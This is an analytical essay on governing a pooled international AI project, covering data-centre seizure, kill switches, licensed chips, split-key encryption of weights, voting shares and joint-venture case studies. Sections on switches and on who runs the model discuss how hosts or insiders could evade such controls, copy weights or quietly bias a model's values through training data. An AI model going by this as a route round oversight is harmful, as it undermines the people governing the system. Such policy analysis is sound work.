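A car plant can lose much of its value when its foreign parent leaves, as happened in Russia. In May 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, Renault handed its Moscow plant to the city, reportedly for one rouble. The city got the buildings, the machines and a trained workforce, but no model to build. Production restarted that November with the Moskvich 3, a Chinese JAC model that arrived in kits. Renault gave up the plant in a sale under pressure, not a seizure, but a government that had seized it would also have had no model to build.

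A data centre isn't tied to one product in this way, because its chips can run any model whose weights the holder has, including a domestic or open-weight one. Running a single copy takes very little of the site, since a one-terabyte model fits in the memory of one server with eight 192-gigabyte chips. The rest can run more copies or train a new model. Host states would probably also already employ many of the local technicians.

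Several things still make a seizure less valuable to the host, above all how quickly chips age. Suppose a seized site holds a tenth of the world's AI compute and everyone else's compute triples each year. After two years the site's share has fallen to about 1.2%. Mines keep their value for decades, so the host states Vernon described could wait. In AI, the host's bargaining power peaks just after a delivery of new chips and falls until the next one, which the other partners can refuse to send.

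Chips also break down. Meta reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that a training run on 16,384 chips had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about 59% of them caused by faults in the chips or their memory. At that rate, such faults would occur roughly once a year for every ten chips. Technicians can clear many of them with a restart, but a state that seized the machines without spares would gradually have to strip some for parts to keep others running.

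Buying replacements could be difficult. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reports that the US rule of 16 November requires licences, starting 90 days later, for advanced chips going to overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies. Smuggling is a risky alternative. In October, Malaysia stopped a $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips declared as electrical components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026).

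The host would also have to pay for electricity. The five-gigawatt data centre that Belfield describes would use about 44 terawatt-hours a year at full load, which would cost $2.2 billion at $50 per megawatt-hour. Software would be a smaller obstacle at first because installed drivers keep working without the manufacturer's help, but the host would no longer receive security fixes or support for new kinds of model.

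None of this helps much if the state that seizes the machines needs them for only a few months. If it expected a decisive advantage from running the latest model immediately, it would care little about the condition of the chips three years later.

### State power over chips and AI services since 2025

No government appears to have seized a working frontier AI data centre in 2025 or 2026, but three cases show what states can do to a chipmaker, an AI service and a data centre.

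#### Nexperia

Nexperia, a Netherlands-based subsidiary of the Chinese company Wingtech, makes simple chips that carmakers use in enormous numbers. It is not a joint venture, but its production chain ran through both Europe and China, and governments in both places intervened.

The United States put Wingtech on its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies, in December 2024. At the end of September 2025, a new rule extended the restrictions to firms at least half owned by a listed company, according to Baker McKenzie's *Dutch government uses rare emergency powers to intervene in Chinese-owned Nexperia* (2025). On 30 September the Dutch government invoked the Goods Availability Act against Nexperia, the first use of that law since 1952. Evertiq's *Netherlands lifts control of Nexperia after talks with China* (2025) reports that the government acted because the chief executive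 had allegedly tried to move technology and other assets to a foreign entity. The Government of the Netherlands' *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025) explains that the order allowed the minister to block or reverse company decisions while normal production continued.

Members of Nexperia's board meanwhile went to the Enterprise Chamber, a company-law division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal. In October the court suspended the chief executive, appointed a temporary director and placed all but one of the shares with an administrator. In its *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025), the Dutch government denied any part in those measures. China responded to the Dutch intervention with export controls on all of Nexperia's Chinese sites.

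The minister suspended the order on 19 November 2025 after talks with China, but the court's measures stayed in force. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, a summary of its February 2026 ruling, stresses that Wingtech's subsidiary still owns the shares and has lost its voting majority only temporarily. It also describes a rift between Nexperia's Chinese divisions and the rest of the company that had severely disrupted production.

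Factories in Hamburg and Manchester made the wafers, the thin discs that carry many chips, and plants in Asia turned them into finished products. About 70% of shipments had come from the plant in Dongguan, in southern China, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). After the split, the Dutch headquarters lost the use of the Dongguan plant, which stopped receiving European wafers. The head of the Chinese business told Yicai that the business began looking for other wafers in late 2025, reached trial production with Chinese suppliers in July and August 2026, and should be able to source all wafers for its three main product lines in China by the end of the year. The Dutch side is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines.

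Courts in China and the Netherlands have since issued conflicting orders. Yicai Global's *Wingtech Secures Freeze on Dutch Chipmaker Nexperia’s China Assets Amid Control Battle* (2026) reported that a court in Dongguan froze about $300 million of Nexperia's assets. On 11 November 2026 the Amsterdam court told Wingtech to withdraw two of its claims in Dongguan and stop obstructing Nexperia's business. According to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026), Wingtech said the fines could reach €300 million and replied that the ruling had no legal effect in China. The court-appointed officials are now looking for investors, and they concede that Wingtech controls the Chinese subsidiaries in practice.

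Each side in the Nexperia dispute ended up controlling the plants on its own territory, regardless of who owned the shares or what a foreign court ruled. A pooled project should expect the same to happen to its data centres. But Nexperia's two halves needed each other, and replacing a missing half took most of a year, so both governments had a reason to negotiate. Data centres in different countries don't depend on one another in this way. If the project split, each host could be running the existing model on its own machines within hours, provided it had the weights.

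#### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A host state can also cut off access to a model without seizing or disabling any chips. On 12 June 2026, the US government directed Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two most advanced models, whether they were inside or outside the country. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, this included the company's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers.

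Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the directive was a letter requiring Anthropic to obtain a licence before any export or transfer of the models. The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic believed the government had learned of a way round Fable's safeguards. It complied, but objected that the technique had uncovered only minor software flaws that other public models could also find.

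The Commerce Department ended the restrictions on 30 June, 18 days later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026). It was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

The same letter sent to a pooled project would be far more damaging, because all the staff sent by the other parents would be foreign nationals. MacAskill's plan would contract the development work out to one or more companies, and names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as examples. Washington could therefore use the American contractor to shut the partners' researchers out of the project, including any machines the contractor ran in Britain or Japan. Unlike Anthropic's customers, a partner that had its own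 copy of the weights and its own operators could physically carry on.

#### Drone strikes on Amazon's data centres

On 1 March 2026, early in the war with Iran, drones directly struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another strike damaged one in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, which advises data-centre operators, called this the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility and said Amazon supported the US military.

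Six months later, Amazon announced that it could not recover data stored only in one of its three UAE zones (separate groups of data centres). Haranas (2026) reported in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that Amazon's Bahrain region was effectively offline. Most customers had resumed work elsewhere, using backups or data they could still reach.

A pooled project could protect its weights in the same way, by keeping encrypted copies in several countries, but it couldn't back up its chips. If the chips are spread over more sites, one attack destroys less of the total, but the project is exposed to more countries' wars, and an enemy of any one member may regard the local data centre as a target.

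### Switches, quotas and controlled chips

#### Kill switches for every founder

MacAskill's plan would give the leaders of all nine founding states access to kill switches, which are meant to stop the United States from taking over the data centres. Half of the data centres would still be in the United States, because it would otherwise be less likely to join and because electricity is generally cheaper and easier to expand there than in other likely founding states. The weights would stay encrypted unless two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine) agreed to unlock them.

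A kill switch can work in two ways. In the first, the machines run until somebody sends a signal to stop, so a host planning a takeover would only have to cut the cable before the signal arrived. In the second, the machines stop unless they regularly receive permission to continue. This design is safer against a takeover because cutting the cable shuts the machines down, but an ordinary network failure would also shut them down.

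MacAskill doesn't settle whether one founder alone could use the switch. If so, the switch would protect even the smallest member, but it would also let that member stop a training run worth billions until the others met its demands. Every founder, not only the host, could then hold up the project. Accidental shutdowns would also be more likely. If each of nine governments had an independent 2% chance a year of shutting the machines down by mistake, the chance of at least one such shutdown in a given year would be about 17%. Requiring several founders to agree would reduce both dangers, but it would give a host more time to disable the switch.

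Encryption protects the weights only until the project decrypts them for use. After that, the project relies on protections built into the chips to keep the host state from copying them.

The larger weakness is that a kill switch can shut down only the project's own machines. The United States has most of the world's AI compute, largely in commercial data centres. If it had a usable copy of the weights, it could run the model there even after its partners switched off the project's machines. The partners' best remaining threat would be to stop supplying the chip industry. MacAskill picks founders such as the Netherlands and Japan partly for this reason, and lists withholding lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips, among the ways of getting the United States to join. This threat is serious before a takeover but would work slowly afterwards, because it would limit the supply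 of new chips while the installed ones kept running.

#### An equal split of inference compute

Goldstein and Salib propose splitting inference compute equally between the United States and China instead of relying on off switches. Each country could keep its half at home, where the other couldn't seize it.

The plan does not say which country would host the training machines, although the joint lab is meant to have the world's largest stock of compute. The host country could seize that stock and train the next model alone. Dividing it between two sites would reduce this risk but make large training runs harder.

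Equality would also be hard to preserve. Many chips can both run and train models, so a government could use part of its inference share for a secret training run. The two halves would become unequal over time unless China could keep buying American chips or make equally good ones. Neither government could be sure that the other had no undeclared data centre.

#### Chips with built-in controls

The project could instead buy chips that enforce its rules. The simplest control checks where a chip is. A trusted server sends it a message, the chip signs a reply, and the time this takes limits how far away it can be, since no signal travels faster than light:

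greatest possible distance = speed of light × response time ÷ 2

A chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. The US Chip Security Act would require some kind of location check to catch smuggling, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A House committee approved a version in March 2026, and by July sources expected the Senate to include the measure in its annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026).

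Location checks on chips would not protect against seizure by a host state, because a seized data centre stays at its authorised address and its chips would still pass the checks.

The project can keep a host state from using seized chips only if the chips can be made to stop working. In one design, often called offline licensing, each chip needs a new digitally signed licence at fixed intervals and shuts down when the old one runs out. A host that seized the site just after a 30-day renewal could use the chips for a month. Daily licences would reduce that to at most a day, but a lost connection would then stop the project within a day.

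Such controls are politically contentious even for chips sold to customers. Nvidia has demanded "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill of that name, replies that the bill's text may not be read as requiring a kill switch. Critics at the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law warn of new security holes and note that the bill orders officials to study further mechanisms, including kill switches. These descriptions can both be accurate, because the bill can order a study of kill switches without requiring them.

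Whoever signs the licences has power over every site. If the signer were an American company, a letter like the one Anthropic received could close data centres around the world. The founders could split the signing key so that six of nine holders had to agree, as in MacAskill's scheme for the weights. That might satisfy allies, but probably not Beijing, whose internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected back doors in its H20 chips. Nvidia denied having built any. The controls would not last indefinitely, since a captor could keep the chips in a laboratory for as long as it took to defeat the lock. However, the controls might only need to hold until the chips were out of date.

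### Data centres as mutual hostages

Partners can also protect themselves by each having something valuable on the other's territory. A government is then likely to seize a site only if

value of what it seizes > value of its own assets abroad + value of continued cooperation

The economist Oliver Williamson analysed such arrangements in *Credible Commitments* (1983). In his account, a good hostage is worth a great deal to the party that gives it and little to the party that holds it, so the holder has no wish to keep it. A car plant that can't run without its parent company's parts is close to a good hostage. A data centre is a poor one, because its chips are as useful to a state that seizes them as to their owner. Licensed chips would make it a better hostage, because they would soon stop working after a seizure.

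Hostages also fail to deter seizure when they are unequal. In MacAskill's plan, the eight founders other than the United States would host half the machines, or 6.25% each if they shared them evenly, and hold 15% of the equity, or about 1.9% each. If members used the machines in proportion to their equity, a small founder that seized its local site would get more than three times its normal share. If the United States seized the machines on its soil, its share would fall from 52% to 50%, but it could use them without asking anyone. It would also have so much compute outside the project that it could do without the sites abroad.

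Timing matters as much. Continued cooperation is valuable while the partners expect several more generations of models. Its value could collapse for a partner that believed the next model would settle the race, because exclusion from later models would then matter little. A government preparing to leave could also reduce its exposure by sending new chips only to its own territory and finding reasons to delay deliveries abroad. The other partners should treat an unexplained change in deliveries as a warning.

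In Goldstein and Salib's lab, China and the United States would have hardly any of each other's computing power to seize or switch off if each kept its inference compute at home. They could instead put part of China's share in Nevada and part of America's in Guizhou. But each government would then be running its models in buildings guarded by its main rival, and neither would put military work there. The machines placed abroad would do less important work, so the threat of losing them would deter less.

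### Eight ways to leave

A departing partner's capabilities depend on which of the three assets it takes. In the table, "weights" means a complete, unencrypted copy of the current model, "team" means enough people who know how to lead a frontier training run, and "compute" means enough working chips to carry one out. The answers apply to the day the partner leaves, before it buys or hires anything.

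| Weights | Team | Compute | Run the current model? | Build the next one? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, by training from scratch |
| No | No | Yes | No | No, but it can run open-weight models |
| Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Yes | No | No | No | No |
| No | Yes | No | No | No |
| No | No | No | No | No |

All four combinations without compute leave the partner with nothing it can use immediately, but some are worse than others. A partner with the weights and the team can run the current model as soon as it rents chips, and can start on the next one if it finds enough of them. A partner with only the weights can also run the current model on rented chips, while one with only the team has to pay for a full training run before it has a model of its own. How long recovery takes depends largely on whether the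 states that control the chip supply allow the partner to buy chips.

Running the current model also takes far less compute than training the next one. One server may be enough to run a copy, whereas training a successor takes tens of thousands of chips for months. A small founder that left MacAskill's project with a copy of the weights and its local data centre could therefore run the model for its own ministries and companies but probably not build a successor. If the chips needed licences, its former partners could stop renewing them, leaving it with the weights but no usable chips.

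A Chinese parent leaving Goldstein and Salib's lab would be in a much stronger position, because it would have the weights, its half of the inference compute and the researchers it had called home. Its next model might be smaller or slower to train unless the training machines stood on its territory.

The United States is the hardest case for MacAskill's safeguards. Suppose it left, and the other founders switched off every project site and refused to unlock the weights, which nobody had yet copied. The United States would lose the current model but keep the American contractor's staff and the country's commercial data centres (the third row of the table). It could start training a replacement immediately, so the switches and the encryption would set it back by one training run.

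## Control: ownership shares, votes and who runs the machines

A parent whose own people run a pooled project can get more than its share from inside, with much the same result as if it had left or seized a data centre. Contracts between parents therefore have to cover three kinds of power. Equity entitles its owner to a share of the profits and the money from any sale. Voting rights determine who wins when the owners or their directors disagree. Operational control usually belongs to whoever appoints the managers, holds the passwords and understands the machines.

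A contract can set ownership shares and votes precisely, but operational control is harder to write down because it shifts whenever someone new gets access or an experienced engineer leaves.

### What studies of venture control found

The management scholar Peter Killing studied 37 joint ventures, mostly in North America and western Europe, for *Strategies for Joint Venture Success* (1983). In dominant-parent ventures, as Killing called them, one parent ran the business almost as if it were the sole owner, with little involvement from its partner. In shared-management ventures, both parents supplied managers and helped run the business. Managers rated the dominant-parent ventures considerably more successful, and fewer of them ended in liquidation or a major reorganisation. Killing thought that managers with two bosses decide more slowly and spend too much time explaining themselves, but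 still recommended shared management where a venture needed both parents' skills every day.

Studies elsewhere gave different results. In *The Characteristics of Joint Ventures in Developed and Developing Countries* (1985), Paul Beamish found that ventures in developing countries tended to do worse when the foreign parent dominated. In a 2000 study of ventures in Hungary, Kevin Steensma and Marjorie Lyles found that lopsided control led to conflict between the parents and made failure more likely.

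Michael Geringer and Louis Hébert argued in *Control and Performance of International Joint Ventures* (1989) that such results were hard to compare because researchers treated control as a single quantity. They divided it into mechanisms, the means a parent uses, such as votes, vetoes, the right to appoint managers, or a technology contract; extent, how tightly the parent controls the venture; and focus, which activities it controls. A parent might leave sales and hiring to its partner and control product design tightly. Since supervision takes time and slows the venture, Geringer and Hébert thought a parent should concentrate its control on the activities that matter most to its own strategy.

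Later work mostly supports the idea of focus. Hans Mjoen and Stephen Tallman surveyed Norwegian parent companies in 1997 and found that control over particular activities explained a parent's sense of control better than the size of its stake did. Chang-Bum Choi and Paul Beamish compared 71 ventures in South Korea in 2004 and found that the best performers split control, with each parent running the activities it was best at.

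These studies are small, and many rely on managers' own ratings of success. Parents also choose how to divide control, so a venture with a dominant parent may do well because its task was simple enough for one parent to handle.

A larger difficulty in applying these studies to AI is that they measured how well ventures performed and whether they survived, whereas members of a pooled project would also care who ends up in charge of the technology. A dominant American parent would probably make decisions faster, which is one of MacAskill's reasons for letting the United States settle most matters. But the main aim of the plan is to keep any single country from controlling superintelligent AI, and a lab could run smoothly under one government and still fail to achieve that.

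### How state-owned parents held more power than their shares

A typical Chinese car venture was formally an equal partnership between two companies. But Bai and colleagues point out that the Chinese partners were always state-owned, which gave the government a great deal of control over the ventures' key decisions.

The state could influence a venture without winning votes in the boardroom. The Communist Party chooses the heads of the largest state-owned carmakers and can move them between competitors, as in 2015, when it made the chairman of Dongfeng the head of its rival FAW. A Chinese director of a venture therefore had reason to think about the Party's wishes as well as the venture's profits. In 2017 Reuters reported that some foreign companies were under pressure to rewrite their agreements with state-owned partners to give the Party the final say over business operations and investments.

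Foreign parents too had more power than their shares gave them, because they could withhold new designs. Chinese law also required unanimous board approval for changes such as dissolving the venture or altering its capital. Either side could therefore block those changes, but only the Chinese side had an owner, the state, that could also change the law.

In most allied designs for a pooled project, the United States would be in a similar position, as the largest parent, the host of many of the machines and the regulator of the American contractor. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic needed no shareholder vote, and the other parents could not vote down a similar order to the project's contractor.

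### Arm China: a dismissed chief executive with the company seal

Arm, the British chip designer owned by Japan's SoftBank, runs its Chinese business through a joint venture, Arm China. In 2020 Arm held 49%, and investors led by the Chinese fund Hopu held the rest, according to the South China Morning Post's *UK chip firm Arm wrestles for control of Chinese joint venture*. Bloomberg reported that China's sovereign wealth fund was among the investors.

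On 4 June 2020 the board voted seven to one to remove the chief executive, Allen Wu. Arm accused Wu of failing to disclose conflicts of interest. According to Data Center Dynamics, Wu had allegedly set up a private investment fund, Alphatecture, which raised money from other companies. The main foreign parent and the main Chinese investor both wanted Wu to go, so the two parents were not blocking each other.

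Wu stayed, and Arm China replied that the board meeting had not been properly convened and that he remained its legal representative, Yicai Global reported. A Chinese company's legal representative is named in the official company register and can sign on the company's behalf. The company also has a seal, or "chop", a stamp that makes contracts and bank instructions binding. Arm said that Wu refused to hand over Arm China's seal, according to Pan in the South China Morning Post. A company normally has to stamp its application to register a new legal representative, so the board needed the seal to replace Wu.

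PC Gamer's *Arm China finally boots rogue CEO that's held it hostage* describes how the seal let Wu ignore the board for almost two years. Wu ran the venture as an independent company. Tyson's *Arm Retakes Control of China Operation, Erratic CEO Replaced* reports that the venture refused an outside audit, which became an obstacle to Nvidia's planned purchase of Arm, and boasted of more than 400 researchers of its own.

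In April 2022 the board voted unanimously to appoint two new chief executives. Arm (2022) announced that this time the Shenzhen authorities had registered one of them as legal representative. Tyson could not establish how Arm and SoftBank had won the authorities' cooperation, but cited a Financial Times suggestion that Arm's decision to transfer its shares in the venture had helped. Even after the new appointments, Arm told investors in its 2023 listing prospectus that neither it nor SoftBank controlled the venture's operations, although the venture brought in about a quarter of Arm's revenue.

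The votes took effect only when a local government office accepted them. In an AI project, administrator accounts would serve the same purpose as the seal, and the state hosting the machines could decide whose orders the guards and technicians obey, much as the Shenzhen registry decided whether to accept the votes. The project could divide its accounts among several people, which is hard to do with a single stamp. But Wu defied both main groups of shareholders, while an administrator who defied the board of a pooled project might have a government's support.

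### Who would run a pooled model?

An administrator is a user with permission to create accounts, change other people's access, read protected files and turn off the logs that record these actions. Any AI lab needs administrators, and in MacAskill's plan they would presumably work for the contractor. The board could give them orders, but it would depend on them, or on someone with equal access, to find out whether they had obeyed.

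The table lists the main decisions under Forethought's published plan and draft treaty, along with the people who could act without asking for approval. "Major" decisions need a special majority, while the United States can settle ordinary ones alone.

| Decision | Type | Who could act without a vote |
|---|---|---|
| Granting administrator access | Not listed as major, so presumably ordinary | Existing administrators |
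| Setting the model's intended values | Major | Staff who choose training data and grade the model's answers |
| Starting a training run | Not listed as major, but subject to a safety policy that needs a special majority | Staff who assign jobs to the chips |
| Deploying a model | Major | Staff who run the servers |
| Releasing the weights | Major | Anyone who can copy the unencrypted file |

A vote on the model's values, for example, would not be enough to control them. Developers usually describe how a model should behave in a document, often called a model specification or constitution, and train the model to follow it. MacAskill wants constraints on this document to prevent the model from being loyal to any one country or person. The parents could all approve the text, but the model's behaviour also depends on thousands of training examples and on how staff score its answers. Somebody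 at the contractor could add examples that made the model favour one government in rare situations. To control the values, the other parents would need access to the training data and enough compute and expertise to test the finished model themselves.

Approving training runs is also difficult because a lab starts many of them. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a board of technical experts for an AGI project under the US government. Congress would give the board legal power to approve or reject new models and wider permissions for AI systems. Technical staff would have to report to the board at regular intervals, whenever the project increased its training compute by a set amount, and whenever a model showed one of a list of dangerous capabilities. The staff could also trigger an emergency pause themselves. A pooled project could use the same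 triggers so that its board didn't have to consider every small experiment. The board would still rely on what the staff reported, so the project's members would need their own inspectors. Otherwise they could end up like Arm China's shareholders, who couldn't get an audit.

Releasing the weights is irreversible, unlike deploying a model, which the board can later withdraw. Once an engineer has published the weights, a vote against publication has no effect.

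### Working through MacAskill's voting rule

MacAskill's plan allocates 52% of the equity to the United States, 15% to the other eight founders and 23% to later members. The remaining 10% is for countries in good standing, meaning those that have agreed not to train frontier models. Most decisions need a simple majority of votes, which the United States has by itself. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

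The first of those conditions looks like a serious limit on a country with 52%. But companies and individuals can buy equity without getting votes, and the plan doesn't make clear whether the 10% for countries in good standing carries any. If some shares don't vote, the American share of the votes is larger than 52%:

US share of votes = 52 ÷ (67 + v)

Here 67 is the equity of all nine founders, in percentage points, and v is the voting equity that other countries hold.

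| Equity that carries votes | US share of votes | Does the US have two-thirds alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Founders only (v = 0) | 77.6% | Yes |
| Founders and countries in good standing (v = 10) | 67.5% | Yes |
| Founders and later members, if countries buy all 23% (v = 23) | 57.8% | No |
| All of it (v = 33) | 52% | No |

The United States has two-thirds of the votes as long as v is no more than 11. This would be true on the project's first day, before it sold any shares, and could remain true indefinitely if companies bought most of the shares for sale. In the last row, by contrast, the United States and all eight other founders together would have only 67% of the votes, just above the threshold.

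The count of founders is therefore the more dependable check. A major decision needs two-thirds of the nine founders, or six, so the United States needs five of the other eight, however many votes it has. Any four founders can block such a decision. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which MacAskill includes for their role in making chips, could do this together, as could Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The United States can block any decision alone, because the rest of the world can never hold more than 48% of the equity.

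MacAskill's draft treaty requires two-thirds of the votes for major decisions, which include choosing the contractor, releasing weights and amending the treaty, but it does not also require a minimum number of founders to agree. Read literally, it would let the United States make all of these decisions alone on the first day. The omission is probably an oversight in a text that MacAskill calls work in progress, but negotiators who started from the draft would need to correct it. They would also have to settle who decides whether a question is major. If that were an ordinary decision, the United States could classify a disputed question as ordinary.

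### What Intelsat's members agreed

MacAskill modelled the plan on the satellite organisation Intelsat. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains how Intelsat's members divided control. Under the interim agreements of 1964, votes depended on expected use of the system, which the members estimated from international telephone traffic. Long-distance calls within the United States, including those to Hawaii and Guam, also counted, so the United States began with 60.1% of the votes. New members could together receive at most 17%, and the American share could not fall below 50.5%.

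For 14 kinds of important decision, the United States needed allies with another 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so at least one European country had to agree. For some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement dropped to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. The Europeans could therefore delay those decisions but not block them. In practice, members took most decisions unanimously.

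This rule avoids the weakness in MacAskill's two-thirds threshold because it required allied votes in addition to the American ones, however large the American share was.

Operational control was much less balanced. An American company, COMSAT, managed the whole system and represented the United States on the governing committee. It had ordered the first satellite before the other countries signed. European governments had considered building a rival system but realised they lacked the technology, so they accepted American management in return for a share of the contracts, access to technical information and a promise to renegotiate.

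The United States kept that promise. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped its votes at 40%, and Intelsat took over its own management from COMSAT in a transition that lasted until 1979. This is evidence that a dominant parent will sometimes give up control on schedule. But the United States wanted a worldwide network partly to win over developing countries during the Cold War, and losing some votes over satellites didn't threaten its security.

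MacAskill's treaty would also be temporary, with permanent arrangements due no later than five years after the project develops AGI or 2045, whichever is sooner. A country that had led the project until then might have gained so much military and economic power that the others could no longer make it share control.

### Splitting the key to the weights

Votes need a way to take effect even if the people running the machines object. MacAskill's plan provides this with encryption that unlocks only if six of the nine founders agree. The cryptographer Adi Shamir described a way to divide the key to such encryption in *How to Share a Secret* (1979).

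Suppose the key is the number 7 and any two of three members should be able to recover it. A computer draws a straight line that starts at 7 and rises by a random amount, say 4, at each step. The line's values at steps one, two and three are 11, 15 and 19, and each member gets one. The members with 11 and 19 can work out that the line rises by 8 over two steps, or 4 per step, so it must have started at 7. A member with only the 11 learns nothing about the key, because a line through that point could have started anywhere.

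For six of nine founders, the computer uses a curve that takes six points to identify:

1. The project encrypts the weights with a key K, which is a very large random number.
2. A computer chooses five more random numbers, a₁ to a₅, and forms the curve f(x) = K + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵.
3. It gives the first founder the value f(1), the second f(2), and so on up to f(9). Then it erases K and the curve.
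4. If six founders later combine their values, only one curve of this kind fits all six. They can work it out and read K from its starting point, f(0).
5. If only five combine their values, some curve fits for every possible K, so they know no more about the key than an outsider does.

Real systems work with remainders after division by a large prime number, so nobody can learn anything from the size of a value. The founders could also lose three of the nine values and still unlock the weights.

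Of the 84 possible groups of six, 28 don't include the United States. The keys would therefore give it less power than its votes do, since six allies with an encrypted copy could open it against American wishes. The United States would probably ask for a second layer of encryption with a key that only it held. That would restore its veto, and the other founders could still refuse.

The main limit of split keys is that a model can't run while its weights are encrypted, because chips have to multiply the actual weights. Some machine has to decrypt them first, and anyone who fully controls that machine may be able to copy them. During training this risk lasts for months, because the weights change at every step and have to stay readable at the training site. The contractor's administrators could copy them before anyone had split a key.

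ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's system of names, protects a backup of its most important key in a similar way, with five of seven trusted people needed to recover it. The key itself stays inside sealed devices, which staff use a few times a year to sign small files. A deployed AI model, by contrast, works all day on thousands of servers. Researchers can compute on data that stays encrypted throughout, but their methods are still far too slow for a frontier model. Chips of the kind the SL5 draft calls for, which decrypt data only inside the processor, are more practical, but the founders would then be relying on the company that designed them.

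Split keys mainly protect stored copies. They could stop a departing parent from opening a backup held in its own country, but not from keeping a copy it made while the model was running.

### Microsoft and OpenAI

The partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI combines one company's compute with the other's research, though it is not a joint venture. Its terms show how two parties have divided control over frontier models. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft held a stake of roughly 27%, worth about $135 billion, according to Microsoft (2025). The non-profit OpenAI Foundation held slightly less but could appoint and remove the company's directors, so the largest investor couldn't choose the board.

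Having the votes didn't guarantee control either. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft had no seat on the board, but it offered jobs to Altman and the staff, and almost all of OpenAI's employees threatened to accept. The directors had followed their own rules, but they couldn't run the company without its researchers, and Altman was back within five days.

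The companies changed their agreement again in April 2026, as Microsoft (2026) announced.

| Subject | Terms of October 2025 | Terms of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Until 2032, exclusive until AGI | Until 2032, not exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to research methods | Until 2030, or until experts confirm AGI if that is sooner | Not mentioned in the announcement |
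| Where OpenAI's products run | Access for software developers only on Microsoft's cloud until AGI | Any cloud, though products normally launch first on Microsoft's |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until experts confirm AGI | Until 2030, up to a total cap, regardless of technical progress |

Under the 2025 agreement, Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods could end early, but it kept its rights to the model's weights and design and the code for running and adapting it. If Microsoft and OpenAI fell out, Microsoft could continue to run the models it had licensed but would need its own researchers to develop new ones. The agreement also confirmed that Microsoft could pursue AGI alone or with others.

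Microsoft's control over OpenAI's compute weakened once OpenAI could get it elsewhere. In 2025 Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. According to Directions on Microsoft (2026), Amazon later said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, which planned to use two gigawatts of Amazon's chips. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the deal but took no legal action. By then it had a strong interest in OpenAI's growth. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in revenue in the quarter to 30 September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total.

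The declaration of AGI proved a poor basis for dividing control. Under the original terms, OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI, and Microsoft's licence would not cover AGI systems. This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute the declaration. In 2025 they agreed that independent experts would verify any declaration. Six months later they replaced the AGI test for payments with a date and a cap, which Directions on Microsoft interprets as the end of the AGI clause.

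MacAskill's treaty contains a similar trigger, because its permanent arrangements depend on when the project develops AGI, and an expert committee may have to decide when that is. The interim terms favour the United States, so it would benefit from a late declaration. A fixed date would be harder to manipulate but might be badly timed.

### TikTok's recommendation algorithm

In TikTok's American joint venture, one side runs the machines and the other wrote the software. Congress passed a law in 2024 that would ban the app unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold its US business. ByteDance instead formed a joint venture in January 2026. It kept 19.9%, while the software company Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX took 15% each, according to Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*. Fortune (2025)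 reported from a company memo that affiliates of ByteDance's existing investors would hold another 30.1%. Americans hold a majority of the seven board seats.

The venture also controls much of the app's operation. It stores US users' data on Oracle's servers, decides what content to remove, and reviews the source code. It uses American data to retrain the recommendation algorithm, which chooses the videos each user sees. TikTok's global business still runs advertising and e-commerce in the United States.

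But ByteDance still owns the algorithm and licenses it to the venture for a fee, according to a memo by TikTok's chief executive that Trivium China (2026) cites. Fortune (2026) found that the arrangement looked much like one ByteDance had proposed years earlier. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, criticizes the arrangement because TikTok had already been retraining the algorithm on American data before the deal (FDD, 2026).

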